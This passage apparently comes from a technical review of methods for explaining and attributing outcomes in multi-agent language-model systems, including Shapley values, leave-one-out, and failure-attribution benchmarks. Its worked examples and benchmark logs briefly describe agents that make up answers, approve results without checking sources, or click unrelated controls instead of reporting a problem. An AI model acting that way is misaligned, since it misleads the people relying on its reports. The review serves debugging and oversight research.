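Whether a language model can replace human judges depends on what it has to assess. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared language-model judges with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. The models and the people agreed closely on whether an explanation identified the cause and helped with a fix, but less on whether it was brief enough. *XAI-Arena* (2026) notes that a language model's judgments also depend on the wording of the instructions and on which model is used.

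This suggests that AXIS's correctness scores are more reliable than its preference scores. Gyevnár and colleagues read the judge's reasons and found that it often gave low preference scores to explanations without exact times or distances, which a passenger would probably not want. Llama had instructions to be concise, so its lower preference scores may reflect the judge's bias toward exact details rather than worse explanations.

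The prediction scores have a different weakness. They show only what helped Claude 3.5 make predictions, not what would help a person. A person might understand a long explanation that confused the model, or the reverse. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has both people and language models predict a model's answers with and without an explanation, so researchers can check this by comparing how much each group gains.

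Researchers can also test an explanation with a new experiment instead of relying on opinions. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), an AI agent investigates why a language model behaved unexpectedly by editing the prompt and running the model again. The explanation is useful if it helps someone predict whether a further edit will change the behaviour, which researchers check by running the model on the edited prompt. According to Anthropic's account of the work, the scores come only from these measured outcomes.

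The same approach would suit AXIS well because it already has a simulator. After reading an explanation of the lane change, the judge could predict whether the focal car would still move left if vehicle 1 cut in but did not slow down. Running that case in the simulator would then provide the answer. The case must be one that AXIS has not already simulated, or the explanation could repeat the result.

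### Repairing a broken agent

Gyevnár is also involved in a plan to test AXIS by whether it helps fix a faulty agent. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose giving an AI coding agent a program with a deliberate fault and one explanation method. The coding agent can use the method repeatedly while it looks for the fault. The score measures how much of the lost performance it restores:

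(performance after repair − performance when broken) / (performance without the fault − performance when broken)

Suppose an agent controls traffic lights and scores 100 normally, 20 with the fault and 80 after the repair. The repair recovers 60 of the 80 lost points, so the repair score is 0.75. If the coding agent can reach 0.60 without any explanation method, the method gets credit for only 0.15. This comparison matters because a capable coding agent may find the fault by reading the program.

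Some of the planned faults are hard to see in the code, such as a traffic-light controller that trained on quiet roads and then has to manage rush hour. Rachum and colleagues expect some explanation methods to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a true but irrelevant symptom. They have published the design but no results yet. They also warn that a method that helps a coding agent may not help a person, and plan to compare the two in a small interview study.

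### More agents and other settings

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS only on driving, with at most five vehicles. They say it is unclear how the method would scale to settings with many more agents, such as warehouse robots.

The number of rounds is one obstacle. Ten rounds are enough to remove each of the other four vehicles in a five-vehicle scene, but with twenty vehicles, as in CEMA's largest test, they would not be enough to remove each of the others once, let alone in pairs. The language model would have to guess which vehicles are worth testing, and its guesses seem least reliable when the cause is unusual, as in the scenes with irrational drivers. More rounds would also produce more text, and Gyevnár and colleagues found that the language models relied too heavily on the latest result. Having the language model guess each agent's contribution without re-running the simulation would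 take less computation, but would lose the main advantage over the baseline.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) applies similar ideas outside traffic, to a language-model agent that controls a communications network for a human operator. The operator can ask what would have happened if they had given a different instruction, and a simulation provides the network's response. The intervention changes what the person said, which none of AXIS's four queries can do.

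*Ask WhAI* (2026) is closer to the multi-agent problem. It records and replays discussions between language-model agents that act as medical specialists and share a patient's record. A researcher can pause the replay, question an agent about its beliefs without the other agents seeing the exchange, and insert new evidence to see whether those beliefs change. In AXIS's hidden-vehicle scenes, an equivalent query would change what a driver had seen without changing the traffic.

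## Removal experiments: dividing an outcome among agents

AXIS removes a vehicle to test whether that vehicle influenced a single lane change. Researchers can also use removal to explain a group outcome, by running a team with and without one agent and treating the difference in the result as that agent's contribution. Because agents duplicate one another's work and depend on one another, the contribution varies with which other agents are present and what replaces the removed agent.

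### A team with two interchangeable agents

Suppose three language-model agents have to write a program. Only agent C can write code. Agents A and B each look up the documentation C needs, and help from either one is enough. A working program scores 1 and a failure scores 0.

Leave-one-out measures an agent's contribution by removing that agent alone. Without C the team fails, so C scores 1. Removing only A or only B leaves the other to supply the documentation, so the team still succeeds and each scores 0. These scores correctly show that the team can spare either agent, but a developer who removes both A and B as useless will have a team that fails. This is over-determination, as with the two AI reviewers.

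The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids the problem by considering smaller teams too. Suppose the agents join the team one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the outcome changes when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders.

| Order of joining | Agent whose arrival makes the team succeed |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
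| B, A, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C gets the credit in four of the six orders, and A and B get it in one each. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B.

The general formula for agent i in a team of n agents is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that does not contain i, including the empty group. Here v(S) is the result that group S achieves, and |S| is the number of agents in it. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Adding agent A changes the result only when S contains C alone. The fraction is then 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6, which is A's value.

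The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- the values add up to the whole team's result, measured from the result with no agents;
- interchangeable agents get equal values;
- an agent that never changes the result gets zero;
- when two results are added together, such as scores on two tasks, so are the values.

These conditions are reasonable for dividing something fairly, but they do not mean that A caused one sixth of the program. A developer deciding whether to drop A learns more from A's leave-one-out score.

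Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. If B did not exist, the team would need both A and C, so each would score 1, although their shared result is worth only 1. The Shapley value would give each of them 1/2. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tested this on an artificial run that ended badly only if two particular steps both went wrong. Shah removed a step by resampling its decision from the same policy. Resampling every step would have lowered the chance of a bad outcome by 0.91. Scoring the steps separately gave a total above 0.91, while the estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two faulty steps and about zero for a third.

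### Too many groups to run

An exact Shapley value requires the result of every possible group of agents. A team of n agents has 2ⁿ groups, or 8 for three agents, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Leave-one-out needs only n + 1 results, one for the full team and one with each agent removed. Language-model agents also behave differently from run to run, so researchers have to run each group several times.

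Researchers therefore often estimate Shapley values by random sampling. They draw a joining order at random, add the agents one by one, record how much each addition changes the result, and average over many orders. A thousand orders of twenty agents require about 20,000 results instead of a million. Researchers need about four times as many orders to halve the typical error.

Two variants account for how a team is organised. The Owen value is for teams divided into departments. It averages over the orders in which whole departments join and the orders in which agents join within each one. The Myerson value accounts for who can communicate with whom, and treats a group whose members cannot all reach one another as separate smaller groups.

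### Early use on trained teams

*Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) applied the Shapley value to teams of agents that had learned by trial and error. In one game, three predators chased a faster prey, and making a predator faster raised its Shapley value. In another, six agents harvested apples. One agent had a value near zero, and the researchers saw it wander without picking any apples. When they removed it, the team's total reward stayed at about 450.

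Heuillet and colleagues also had to decide what an absent agent would do, and tried three substitutes: doing nothing, acting at random and copying another agent's actions. In the apple game, the values based on doing nothing differed from those based on copying by an average of 73 reward units, while those based on acting at random differed from those based on copying by only about 20. An agent that moves at random can strip a tree so that no apples grow back, which changes the game for the other agents. The researchers therefore recommended doing nothing as the most neutral substitute.

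Their method was slow, taking about ten hours with five agents and 1,000 samples. It also gave only an average contribution over many games, so it could not explain what happened in one game.

### Crashes and polarisation, one action at a time

Tang and colleagues do explain single runs. In their simulated economy, market and social network, they treat each agent's action at each step as a separate player with its own Shapley value. To evaluate a group of actions, they replay those actions as recorded, replace all the others with a "safe" action, and let the simulator's rules determine the result. The values add up to the difference between the actual risk and the risk if every action had been safe.

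In the social network, risk means how widely the agents' opinions vary. In the economy and the market, it means volatility, based on how much inflation or the market's returns change from one step to the next. Both a crash and a sudden boom raise this measure.

To check the sampling, Tang and colleagues ran small versions of the economy and the market with 4 agents and 5 steps. These had 20 actions and 1,048,576 groups, few enough to calculate the exact values. They compared exact and sampled values by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions. Depending on the simulation and the language model, the average similarity was between 0.66 and 0.98 with 10 samples and between 0.991 and 0.999 with 1,000.

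The main experiments also used 1,000 samples but were much larger, averaging about 270 actions in the market, 340 in the economy and 410 in the social network. When more actions share the same total, each value tends to be smaller relative to its sampling error, so the small test is only partial evidence that the values in the main experiments are accurate.

The researchers also ran their deletion test, which replaces the ten highest-scoring actions with safe ones, on scores from other methods. The table gives the average fall in risk across the five language models they used.

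| Method for scoring actions | Economy | Market | Social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 37% | 60% | 22% |
| Leave-one-out | 14% | 43% | 22% |
| Language model, first set of instructions | −5% | 1% | 6% |
| Language model, second set of instructions | 1% | −1% | 7% |
| Random scores | 5% | 2% | 7% |

The Shapley values were clearly better than leave-one-out in the economy and the market, but no better in the social network. The two methods in which a language model read the recorded actions and scored them did no better than chance. Each figure comes from five runs per language model, so small differences mean little. The paper's results for replacing only the top three actions need checking, because the market figures for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku are identical for all five methods, which looks like a copying error.

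Because the values add up, researchers can also total them by step or by agent. In the economy, most of the risk had typically built up with 46% to 79% of the run remaining. In the market and the social network, most of it usually appeared shortly before the event.

Tang and colleagues also conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives an extreme event, but this is too strong for the social network, where the risk was spread over many agents. They base the conclusion on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all agents have equal totals and close to 1 when one agent in a large group has the whole total. It was 0.46 to 0.61 in the economy, 0.43 to 0.51 in the market and 0.33 to 0.40 in the social network. Twenty agents whose totals were in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 would have a Gini coefficient of 0.32, just below the social network's range.

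The replays also leave out reactions, because every action that the researchers do not replace stays as recorded. If one trader's panic selling led nine others to sell, the first trader gets credit only for the effect of its own trades. In the sepsis example, by contrast, Triantafyllou and colleagues let the clinician and the AI respond to the changed treatment. Replaying takes much less computation, because the language models make no new decisions, but it can produce odd histories. A trader whose purchase the researchers have replaced may later try to sell shares that it never bought. The deletion tests work the same way, so they show what the actions did directly, not what would have happened if the agents could have responded.

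### What counts as a safe action

The safe action in the market was to hold, neither buying nor selling. In the social network it was to do nothing, and in the economy it was to work and consume at a fixed rate of 80%. An action identical to the safe one gets a value of zero, because replacing it changes nothing. A trader who holds throughout a crash therefore gets no blame, even if buying would have prevented the crash.

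Suppose a price falls by one point for every share sold and rises by one point for every share bought. One trader sells ten shares and another holds, so the price falls by ten points. If the safe action is to hold, the seller accounts for all ten points. If the safe action is to buy five shares, the price would have risen by ten points had both traders acted safely, so there are 20 points to explain. The seller accounts for 15 of them and the other trader for five.

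Both answers are correct, but they compare the crash with different alternatives. When every trader holds, nobody trades, so the values in the market simulation compare a volatile market with one at a standstill rather than with an ordinary day. In the social network, opinions do not change if everyone is silent, so the values explain only the rise in polarisation since the start, not the initial differences of opinion.

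Replacing actions with safe ones can also raise the risk. In the economy run by the language model Qwen-Plus, replacing three random actions raised it by 86%, and replacing the three with the highest Shapley values raised it by 32%. This may be because the risk measure responds to sudden changes, and a single steady action among erratic ones can create one.

Tang and colleagues used only one safe action in each simulation, so it is unclear how much their rankings depend on that choice. The deletion tests cannot settle this because they use the same safe actions as the values they test. One could check this by recalculating the values with a second reasonable safe action, such as consuming 60% instead of 80%, and seeing whether the same agents still rank highest.

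### Four ways to change an agent

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, made this choice the subject of their study. They used four sets of tasks: crafting items in a game based on Minecraft (PlanCraft), office work (WorkBench), research in a fixed collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus) and programming (LiveCodeBench). Each team had four or five specialised agents, which worked in one of four patterns:

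- independently, without communicating;
- as peers who shared their findings;
- under an orchestrator, an extra agent that assigned the work and wrote the final answer;
- under an orchestrator, with the other agents also sharing findings among themselves.

To measure an agent's effect, the researchers removed the agent, asked a language model to guess what would happen without it, replaced the agent's underlying model, or improved the agent's prompt. An agent's score is the resulting change in the share of tasks the team solved, so a negative score after removal means the team solved fewer tasks without the agent.

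Removing the orchestrator and replacing its model gave very different results. In every team that had an orchestrator, removing it did more harm than removing any other agent, with Shapley values between −0.16 and −0.34. Replacing its model, GPT-5.4, with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B made little difference, changing success by −0.04 to +0.03.

In the programming teams without an orchestrator, removing the Coder had Shapley values of −0.62 and −0.64. The effect was this large partly because the researchers gave only the Coder tools to edit the program. The Coder's abilities also mattered, since giving it a different model lowered success in all four patterns. Improving its prompt raised success by only 0.02 to 0.03, so the agent whose removal mattered most was a poor choice for someone who wanted to improve the team by rewriting one prompt.

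Lu and colleagues tested this last point. An earlier method chooses which prompts to improve by calculating Shapley values from removal experiments. When the researchers improved only the prompt of the agent that this method ranked first, the teams solved 44.2% of tasks on average. When they instead chose the agent by measuring the effect of a new prompt, the average rose to 48.0% with leave-one-out and 49.1% with the Shapley value.

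The choice of substitute model affects the results, just as the choice of safe action does in a simulated market. When the researchers tried five substitutes in another test on PlanCraft, the agents' rankings changed, especially among the less important agents. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, produced almost no useful actions, so using it had much the same effect as removing the agent.

### Asking a language model instead of re-running the team

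Running every group of agents is expensive. On PlanCraft, calculating Shapley values by actually removing agents cost about $705 for one round of all four patterns, while asking a language model to guess the results cost about $27.

The idea of guessing how removing an agent would change the outcome, instead of rerunning the system without it, comes from research on debates between language models. In *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) add one round at the end of a debate, in which the agents update their answers while ignoring what one of them said. This takes fewer queries than repeating the whole debate without that agent.

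Lu and colleagues tested a version in which a separate language model, the judge, predicts whether the team would have succeeded without certain agents. On PlanCraft, its predictions disagreed with the real re-runs in 30% to 52% of cases. Most errors were predictions of success for teams that failed. GPT-5.4 was no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Asking for more reasoning, combining several judgments or having the judge revise its answer did not consistently help.

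Some of this disagreement is due to chance, because two real re-runs can also differ. Repeating the real removals on PlanCraft gave two rankings of the groups that correlated at 0.76 to 0.86. GPT-5-mini's ranking correlated with the real one at 0.72 for teams of peers, close to that range, but at about zero for teams with both an orchestrator and communication between peers.

The judge did well when the answer was obvious. In the programming task with independent agents, it correctly predicted that a group without the Coder could not produce a program. It did worst on BrowseComp-Plus with independent agents, where it ranked the groups in nearly the reverse of their real order. A developer could use such guesses to decide which removals to try first, but should not report them as measurements. These results also don't settle how well the method for debates works, because that method has the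 agents revise their own answers instead of using an outside judge.

### When leave-one-out is enough

Averaged over tasks and patterns, the correlation between the leave-one-out and Shapley value rankings was 0.66 to 0.82, depending on how Lu and colleagues changed the agents. The Shapley value took 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as leave-one-out. Tokens are the units of text that language models process and developers pay for. In tests with other language models, both methods ranked the same agent first in 39 of 47 cases.

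The two methods agree best when one agent is indispensable, because both then give that agent a score far from the others. When the researchers kept the indispensable agent in every group and compared the rankings of the remaining agents, the correlation fell by 0.11 on average.

The WorkBench teams included a real version of agents A and B, in which two agents both handled customer records and email, so adding the second brought no gain. When agents were removed from teams without an orchestrator, the correlation between leave-one-out scores and Shapley values was only 0.50 with independent agents and 0.10 with peers. Leave-one-out gave most agents scores near zero, while the Shapley value credited them for what they contributed to smaller teams.

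Even so, the choice of method rarely changed the outcome much. The researchers changed the top-ranked agent, then the top two, and so on until they had changed the whole team, and averaged the success rates. This average was typically about 0.38, and it was only 0.004 lower with leave-one-out rankings than with Shapley rankings. It understates the difference somewhat because it includes the unchanged and fully changed teams, which are the same for every ranking.

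Leave-one-out is a sensible first step for finding a bottleneck. If several agents score near zero, a developer should also remove those agents in pairs before concluding that the team can do without them. With five agents, this takes at most ten more tests, while computing exact Shapley values would require testing 26 more groups.

### A medical team judged by two standards

An agent's importance also depends on which result the researchers measure. Lu and colleagues examined MDTeamGPT, a team of language-model agents that discusses medical cases. One agent assigns the case to specialists, the specialists discuss it, a lead physician summarises the discussion, and reviewers check the reasoning and the safety of the advice. The researchers replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen 3.5 27B in each role in turn, then measured accuracy on 100 medical exam questions and 200 medical ethics questions.

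The two rankings of the agents were almost the reverse of each other. Replacing the specialists' model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, more than any other replacement. The safety reviewer was an exception, because replacing its model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 0.01 and the ethics score by 0.08.

The researchers then replaced the models behind three roles: the specialists, the agent that assigns cases and the reviewer of the reasoning. These roles seemed to hold back the ethics score while contributing little to diagnosis. After the replacement, the ethics score rose by 4 percentage points and diagnostic accuracy stayed the same. Removing the same number of agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. The roles were therefore useful, and the gain came from changing the models that filled them.

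This is a good example of an explanation that leads to a repair, but the changes are small. A gain of 4 points is about 8 of the 200 ethics questions, and a change of 0.01 in diagnostic accuracy is a single question. The ethics score also measures whether the team can answer questions about ethics, not whether it would treat patients ethically.

### Dividing credit without removing anyone

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) object to re-running teams at all in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They point out that every change to a conversation alters what the later agents read, so their replies can change for reasons that have little to do with the contribution of the agent being assessed. They add that an agent's effect depends on when it speaks and who uses what it says, which a list of the agents present does not record.

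Their method instead uses the record of a single run. A language model starts from the parts of the final answer that earn points and traces each one back to the statements that support it. The method then finds the smallest sets of agents whose statements are enough to support the answer, and calculates Shapley values from those sets.

In one example, agent B finds the key evidence and agent E writes the answer from it. Agent C rewords the evidence, and two other agents produce a background fact and a summary, but the answer does not depend on these three contributions. B and E together are enough to produce the answer, so each gets half of the credit and the others get none.

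On a medical question-answering task with three agents, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than calculating Shapley values by re-running every group. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with a Kendall correlation of 0.81, where 1 means identical order. The method depends on the language model tracing the statements correctly, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single correct way to draw the connections.

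It also measures something different from removal. If C in the programming team happened to use only A's documentation, this method would split the credit equally between A and C and give B nothing. Removal-based Shapley values give A and B equal credit because either could have done the job. Similarly, Suzy and Billy could each have broken the bottle, but only Suzy's rock did. Jiang and colleagues found a related mismatch in larger teams, where an agent that contributed little to an answer's content could still do a lot of damage when it failed.

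### Which question each removal answers

The studies use "importance" and "contribution" for several different quantities. What the researcher puts in the agent's place determines which one a score measures.

| What takes the place of the agent or action | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How much does the team depend on having this agent at all? |
| A fixed safe action, with all other actions replayed | How much did this action directly add, compared with the safe one? |
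| A new decision by the same agent | Would this agent usually have avoided the outcome if it had decided again? |
| A different model in the same role | How much depends on which model fills the role? |
| An improved prompt | How much would the team gain from better instructions for this agent? |
| A language model's guess | What result does the language model expect without the agent? |

The researcher also has to choose which other agents are present. Leave-one-out keeps all of them, so it measures the effect of a small change to the existing team. The Shapley value divides the whole result into shares, but to do so it averages over teams of every size, including many that nobody would ever use.

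A developer who wants to save money by dropping an agent should therefore test the team with only that agent removed, and one who wants to switch an agent to a cheaper model should test that model in the agent's role. An investigator who wants to assign blame also needs a standard for what the agent should have done. A safe action can represent that standard, but someone has to justify the choice. For example, using "hold" as the safe action for every trader in a crash assumes that no trader had a duty to buy.

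## Labelled failure records: which agent caused the failure, and when

Removal experiments are possible only if the team can be run again, but developers often have only the trace of one failed run. They must work out from it which agent went wrong and at which step, a task called failure attribution. Researchers test automatic methods for this task on traces that people have already labelled, so a method's score depends on who labelled the traces and what they meant by "at fault".

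### Two definitions of the step at fault

The most widely used definition of a decisive error comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* An action is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one would have turned the failure into a success. When several actions qualify, they choose the earliest. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead choose the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails.

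The two definitions give different answers for the invented trace below. Five agents have to say how many years passed between the openings of the Sydney Harbour Bridge (1932) and the Golden Gate Bridge (1937).

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the Researcher for both years and the Checker to compare them with the sources |
| 2 | Researcher | Reports 1937 for the Golden Gate and 1923 for Sydney, the year when construction began |
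| 3 | Calculator | Subtracts and gets 14 |
| 4 | Checker | Approves the years without opening the sources |
| 5 | Writer | Answers "14 years" instead of 5 |

Step 2 is the earliest step whose correction would have made the answer right. If the Researcher had reported 1932, the Calculator would have got 5. Correcting step 4 would also have made the answer right, but it comes later.

The point of no return is step 4, when the Checker approved the years. After step 2 the team could still recover, because the Checker was due to compare the years with the sources. No agent after the Checker had that job. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a verifier misses a fact that another agent made up, and they attribute the failure to the verifier.

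Both mistakes were necessary for the failure, so the definitions agree on what caused it and disagree about which cause to select. They also suggest different repairs. A developer who looks for the earliest fix will improve how the Researcher reads sources, while one who looks for the point of no return will make the Checker open those sources, which might also catch other agents' mistakes. If the team had no Checker, both definitions would choose step 2.

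The earliest fix depends on what the later agents do after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that these agents' actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". The earliest fix then never comes after the point of no return, because some continuation still succeeds just before that point, so a different action at that step could have saved the run. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the run continue from the corrected step.

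The difference matters when a run contains two independent mistakes. Suppose the Calculator would have subtracted wrongly whatever years it received, and the Checker checks neither the years nor the subtraction. If the later agents act correctly after a fix, step 2 is the decisive error. If they carry on as before, correcting only step 2 or only step 3 still gives a wrong answer, so the run has no decisive error. In such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the step whose correction reduces the failure most.

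The point of no return depends on which continuations count as feasible. A language model can produce almost any text with some small probability, so the Writer might have looked up the Sydney bridge unasked at step 5. A literal reading of the definition would therefore place nearly every point of no return at the last step. Chen and colleagues avoid this by asking whether an agent responsible for catching the mistake still had a chance to do so, which makes the label partly a judgment about each agent's duties.

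### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 teams of agents. A program called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of the teams, each for a single question, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web and handle files.

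Three experts labelled the logs in three rounds. They first divided the logs among themselves and recorded, for each one, the agent at fault, the step, the reason, and whether they had doubts. They then discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed. Finally, each expert checked another's labels. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. The experts had doubts about 15% to 30% of their own labels, partly because several agents had often made mistakes and the experts had to decide which mistake was decisive.

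Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of having a language model find the answer:

- all-at-once: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step;
- step-by-step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake;
- binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step remains.

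The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of team and over tests with and without the right answer to the team's question.

| Method | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best results, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, come from different methods. All-at-once was best at naming the agent but worse than random choice at naming the step. This can happen because an agent usually acts several times in a run. A prediction can therefore name the right agent but the wrong step, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

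On the Magentic-One logs, Zhang and colleagues combined two of the methods, using all-at-once to choose the agent and then step-by-step on only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy to 12.3%, from 7.9% for step-by-step alone, but used nearly nine times as many tokens as all-at-once. In the longest logs, all three original methods had step accuracy close to zero.

The methods did better at describing a whole set of failures. According to the labels, Magentic-One's web-browsing agent made more decisive errors than any other agent, and all three methods also attributed the most errors to it. A developer deciding which agent to improve could use these totals even though many of the individual answers are wrong.

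Some of the low scores came from the instructions. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the all-at-once test on the Magentic-One logs, but numbered the steps in the log and added a short version of the labellers' guidance. GPT-4o's step accuracy rose from 6% to 24%.

### What each agent had been given

The Who&When logs record what each agent produced, but not the full prompt and context it received. Suppose the Researcher's report contained the right year, but the software that passes messages cut the year off before the report reached the Calculator. A log of outputs would show a correct report followed by a strange calculation, and a reader would probably blame the Calculator. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 Who&When logs and judged that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably find the failure from the outputs alone.

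The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs: 85 by CaptainAgent teams, 91 by Magentic-One and 44 by SWE-agent, a single programming agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components. For every step, it records the agent's input as well as its output. It also includes metadata such as the agents' prompts, their tools and the system's design.

Chen and colleagues measured how much this information helps by withholding parts of it from a language-model agent that can search the trace. They kept the labels the same.

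| Information available | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Removing the inputs lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points for the agent and 11 for the step. Removing the metadata lowered step accuracy by 7 points, and removing both lowered it by 13, which is less than the 18 points the separate losses add up to. The two kinds of information therefore seem to overlap, probably because an agent's input often repeats its instructions. The headline 76% improvement in step accuracy is relative, and corresponds to the rise from 17% to 30% when both inputs and metadata are available.

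This is good evidence that developers should record inputs, which requires little more than storage. But even with everything available, the method picked the wrong step in 70% of cases. In Magentic-One's runs, where most failures begin early, it found only 8% of the failures that began early, compared with 52% of those that began late. An early planning mistake may look reasonable until the plan stops working many steps later.

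### Several defensible answers

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts often disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. Three experts independently examined each of 289 failed runs by Magentic-One and CaptainAgent teams. They could mark any number of steps as contributing to the failure, and explained what the agent should have done instead. Of all the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

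These shares imply that when one expert had marked a step, a second expert chosen at random had also marked it only about 48% of the time. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of a good strategy. In one of the paper's examples, an analyst who expects the team to search the web first faults an early step, while another analyst, who would accept starting with code, considers it reasonable.

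A benchmark that accepts only one answer per log marks a defensible choice as wrong whenever its labellers preferred another. Its scores also don't show how far a method falls below people, because an independent expert would not score 100% either. For these reasons, In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them and score a model on how well its ranking matches. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives most credit for ranking the most frequently marked steps near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.79 on the CaptainAgent runs, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31.

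In and colleagues conclude that earlier reports of poor performance reflect the design of the benchmarks rather than a lack of ability in the models. Their results only partly support this. The models clearly did better than chance, but the 0.44 is a ranking score, which gives partial credit, so it cannot be compared with a step accuracy of 14%. Letting the experts mark any number of steps also lowers agreement, since a strict expert will mark small faults that a lenient one ignores. Chen and colleagues gave their labellers one definition, and agreement before any discussion was higher, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance).

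Who&When has the same difficulty. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of its Magentic-One logs and found the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the fault. For example, the orchestrator told the web agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the web agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. Some logs had more than one of these problems.

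GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the 14 uncertain ones, while GPT-4o did so in 44% and 24%. The gap between clear and uncertain cases may be somewhat exaggerated, because Ma and colleagues noticed the uncertainty while comparing the models' answers with the labels and may have checked most closely the logs where the answers and labels differed.

### Following an error through the log

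Newer methods try to separate the step that introduced an error from the steps that merely passed it on. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, do this with a dependency graph, in which each step is a node and an arrow from one step to a later one means that the later step used something from the earlier one. Their method has five stages:

1. A language model works out the team's message conventions, for example that a tool's result follows a request. A simple program then uses these rules to draw the arrows that the conventions imply.
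2. The method divides a long log into segments. The model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others, and adds arrows wherever a step uses earlier content, such as a number that a later calculation repeats.
3. The model lists every step that may have broken a requirement of the task.
4. For each suspicious step, it traces where the problem came from and whether later steps adopted, worsened or corrected it. The result is a smaller graph of how the failure spread.
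5. The model chooses the decisive error from this smaller graph, by asking whether a correct action was possible at that point and whether it would have saved the run.

In one Who&When log, a team had to count the films shared by two top-ten lists. The web agent retrieved a table at step 12, an assistant compared the lists at step 16, and the team gave its count at step 19. The graph links these steps as 12 → 16 → 19. The table put *Demon Slayer* tenth, but the assistant left it out and included the film in eleventh place, so the team counted five films instead of six. Since the table was right and the comparison was wrong, the method chose step 16, as the labellers had.

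EMFA, a method by Liao and colleagues, first finds the step at which the failure became visible, then follows the arrows back to every step that supplied information for it. A language model then goes through those steps in order and notes where an error entered and where it was passed on, changed or corrected. In the bridge trace, the error enters at step 2, and step 3 only passes it on.

Some failures have no such path, because the agents repeat the same unsuccessful action until time runs out. EMFA also searches for these loops and flags the step that started or sustained the repetition as a possible cause. It takes at most two candidates from the error paths and two from the loops, and a language model judges which repair would have made the run succeed. Step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs fell from 32.8% to 1.7%, or one log out of 58, when the error paths were removed, and accuracy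 on the CaptainAgent logs fell from 50.0% to 33.3% without the loop search.

Wang and colleagues also build a dependency graph, but they add a numerical score for each step. A language model writes a corrected version of every step. A model then predicts the final answer with only step 1 corrected, then with steps 1 and 2 corrected, and so on. A second program measures how close each predicted answer is in meaning to the right one. A step's score is how much closer the predicted answer gets when that step's correction is added to the earlier ones.

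In their example, a team has to find the missing character in a short program. The web agent returns incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passes them on at step 9, and the assistant invents a solution at step 12. The method chooses step 12 because correcting either earlier step would not fully resolve the failure. The scores resemble contributions in a Shapley calculation, except that the method adds corrections in only one order. If two corrections work only together, the later step gets all the credit. The imagined runs also keep later messages that agents wrote in response to the uncorrected steps.

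### Current scores on the same logs

The table compares step accuracy on Who&When. For the first three rows, the last column combines the two groups of logs, counting each log equally.

| Method and language model | Inputs | CaptainAgent teams (126 logs) | Magentic-One (58 logs) | All 184 logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all-at-once, GPT-4o | Task and log | 13.5% | 3.5% | 10.4% |
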